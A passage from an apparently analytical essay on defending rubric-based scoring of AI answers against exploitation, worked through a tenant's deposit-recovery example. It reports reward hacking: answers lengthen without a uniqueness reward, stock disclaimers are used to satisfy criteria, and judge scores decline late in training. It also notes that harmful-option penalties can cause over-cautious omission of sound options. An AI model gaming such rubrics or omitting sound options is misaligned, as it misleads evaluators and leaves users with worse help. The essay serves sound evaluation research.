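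Neither experiment tested whether length affects yes-or-no decisions about individual options. Evaluators can check this for their own judge by padding a sample of answers with text that adds no options and seeing whether the coverage scores rise.

### Defences and what they cost

A length budget is easy to apply, but on its own it favours Answer C. At ten words per suggestion, C is 200 words long, while A's three passages of 100 words come to 300. Dividing the number of options by the number of sentences, as Dietz and colleagues do with nuggets, has the same problem. If each passage in A has five sentences, A scores 3/15, or 0.20, and C scores 6/20, or 0.30. A budget stops a model from padding its answer, but a tight one also removes explanations. Dietz and colleagues ran their system with three different limits, which lets readers check whether a result depends on the budget.

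Requiring a minimum of useful content for each option, such as what it involves and how to start, deals with C more directly. The budget then has to allow for this content. Six options at 50 words each need 300 words, though some options, such as dropping the matter, need less explanation than others. Judging also becomes harder, and a model may learn to meet the minimum with stock phrases. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model improved most on criteria asking for safety disclaimers, which it met 25.6% of the time before training and 60.4% after.

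Merging duplicates stops a model from earning credit for the same option twice. When the viewpoint training left out the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer, which the paper calls reward hacking, while coverage stayed about the same. But giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five listed perspectives. Merging can do similar harm if it combines options that a tenant would want to choose between, such as filing a claim alone and paying a solicitor to do it.

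Scoring also needs a rule for options the answer dismisses. Giving them no credit would remove the reward for the "don't bother" sentence, but it would also discourage honest warnings about options that are poor for this tenant. A fairer rule would give credit when the answer describes the option accurately and gives a sound reason against it, though someone would have to judge the reason.

Validity treats all unsound options alike, although some are far more dangerous than others. Suppose an answer names all six options and also suggests breaking into the flat and taking something worth as much as the deposit. Its harmonic mean is 12/13, or 0.92, well above B's. A separate penalty for harmful options would correct this, but it can make a model too cautious. If a listed option adds 1/6 of a point and a harmful one subtracts 1/2, a model scores higher by leaving out any sound option that the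 judge mistakes for a harmful one more than a quarter of the time. Going to court might be such an option, since a claim can cost money. Listing every harmful suggestion in advance is also difficult.

Hiding the list makes it harder to learn. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms where developers can submit a system for testing without seeing the evaluation materials. But outsiders can't check a hidden list for missing or unsound options, and developers may still learn what scores well by submitting many versions of a system.

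Evaluators can also change the list during training. Yang and colleagues randomly removed some criteria at each step and used the full rubric only for testing. Removing about half of them raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test. Removing near-duplicates together helped further, because otherwise one copy often remains and keeps rewarding the same shortcut. Removing 60% did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

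This method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On the science test, Claude's score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. Stopping at the peak would have avoided most of the damage, but the peak couldn't be identified from GPT-4o-mini's score. Finding it takes regular checks by a better judge, and Claude cost about 20 times as much to run. Random removal is also unsuitable for scoring a single answer, because Answer A could score anything from 0 to 1 depending on which three of the six deposit options were chosen.

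Whichever defences evaluators choose, they should report coverage, validity and the quality of the recommendation separately. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that an answer can present diverse viewpoints and still include some that the relevant population doesn't support. People who rate the recommendation should not see the reference list, because the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found was visible only when the judges worked without the rubrics. Separate reporting takes more work and doesn't produce a single ranking, but it makes the problem with each answer easier to see. Answer C's harmonic mean of 0.46 is close to the 0.50 of an answer that consists of two sound options, but Answer C gives the tenant fourteen bad suggestions to sort through, and the shorter answer leaves out four good options.
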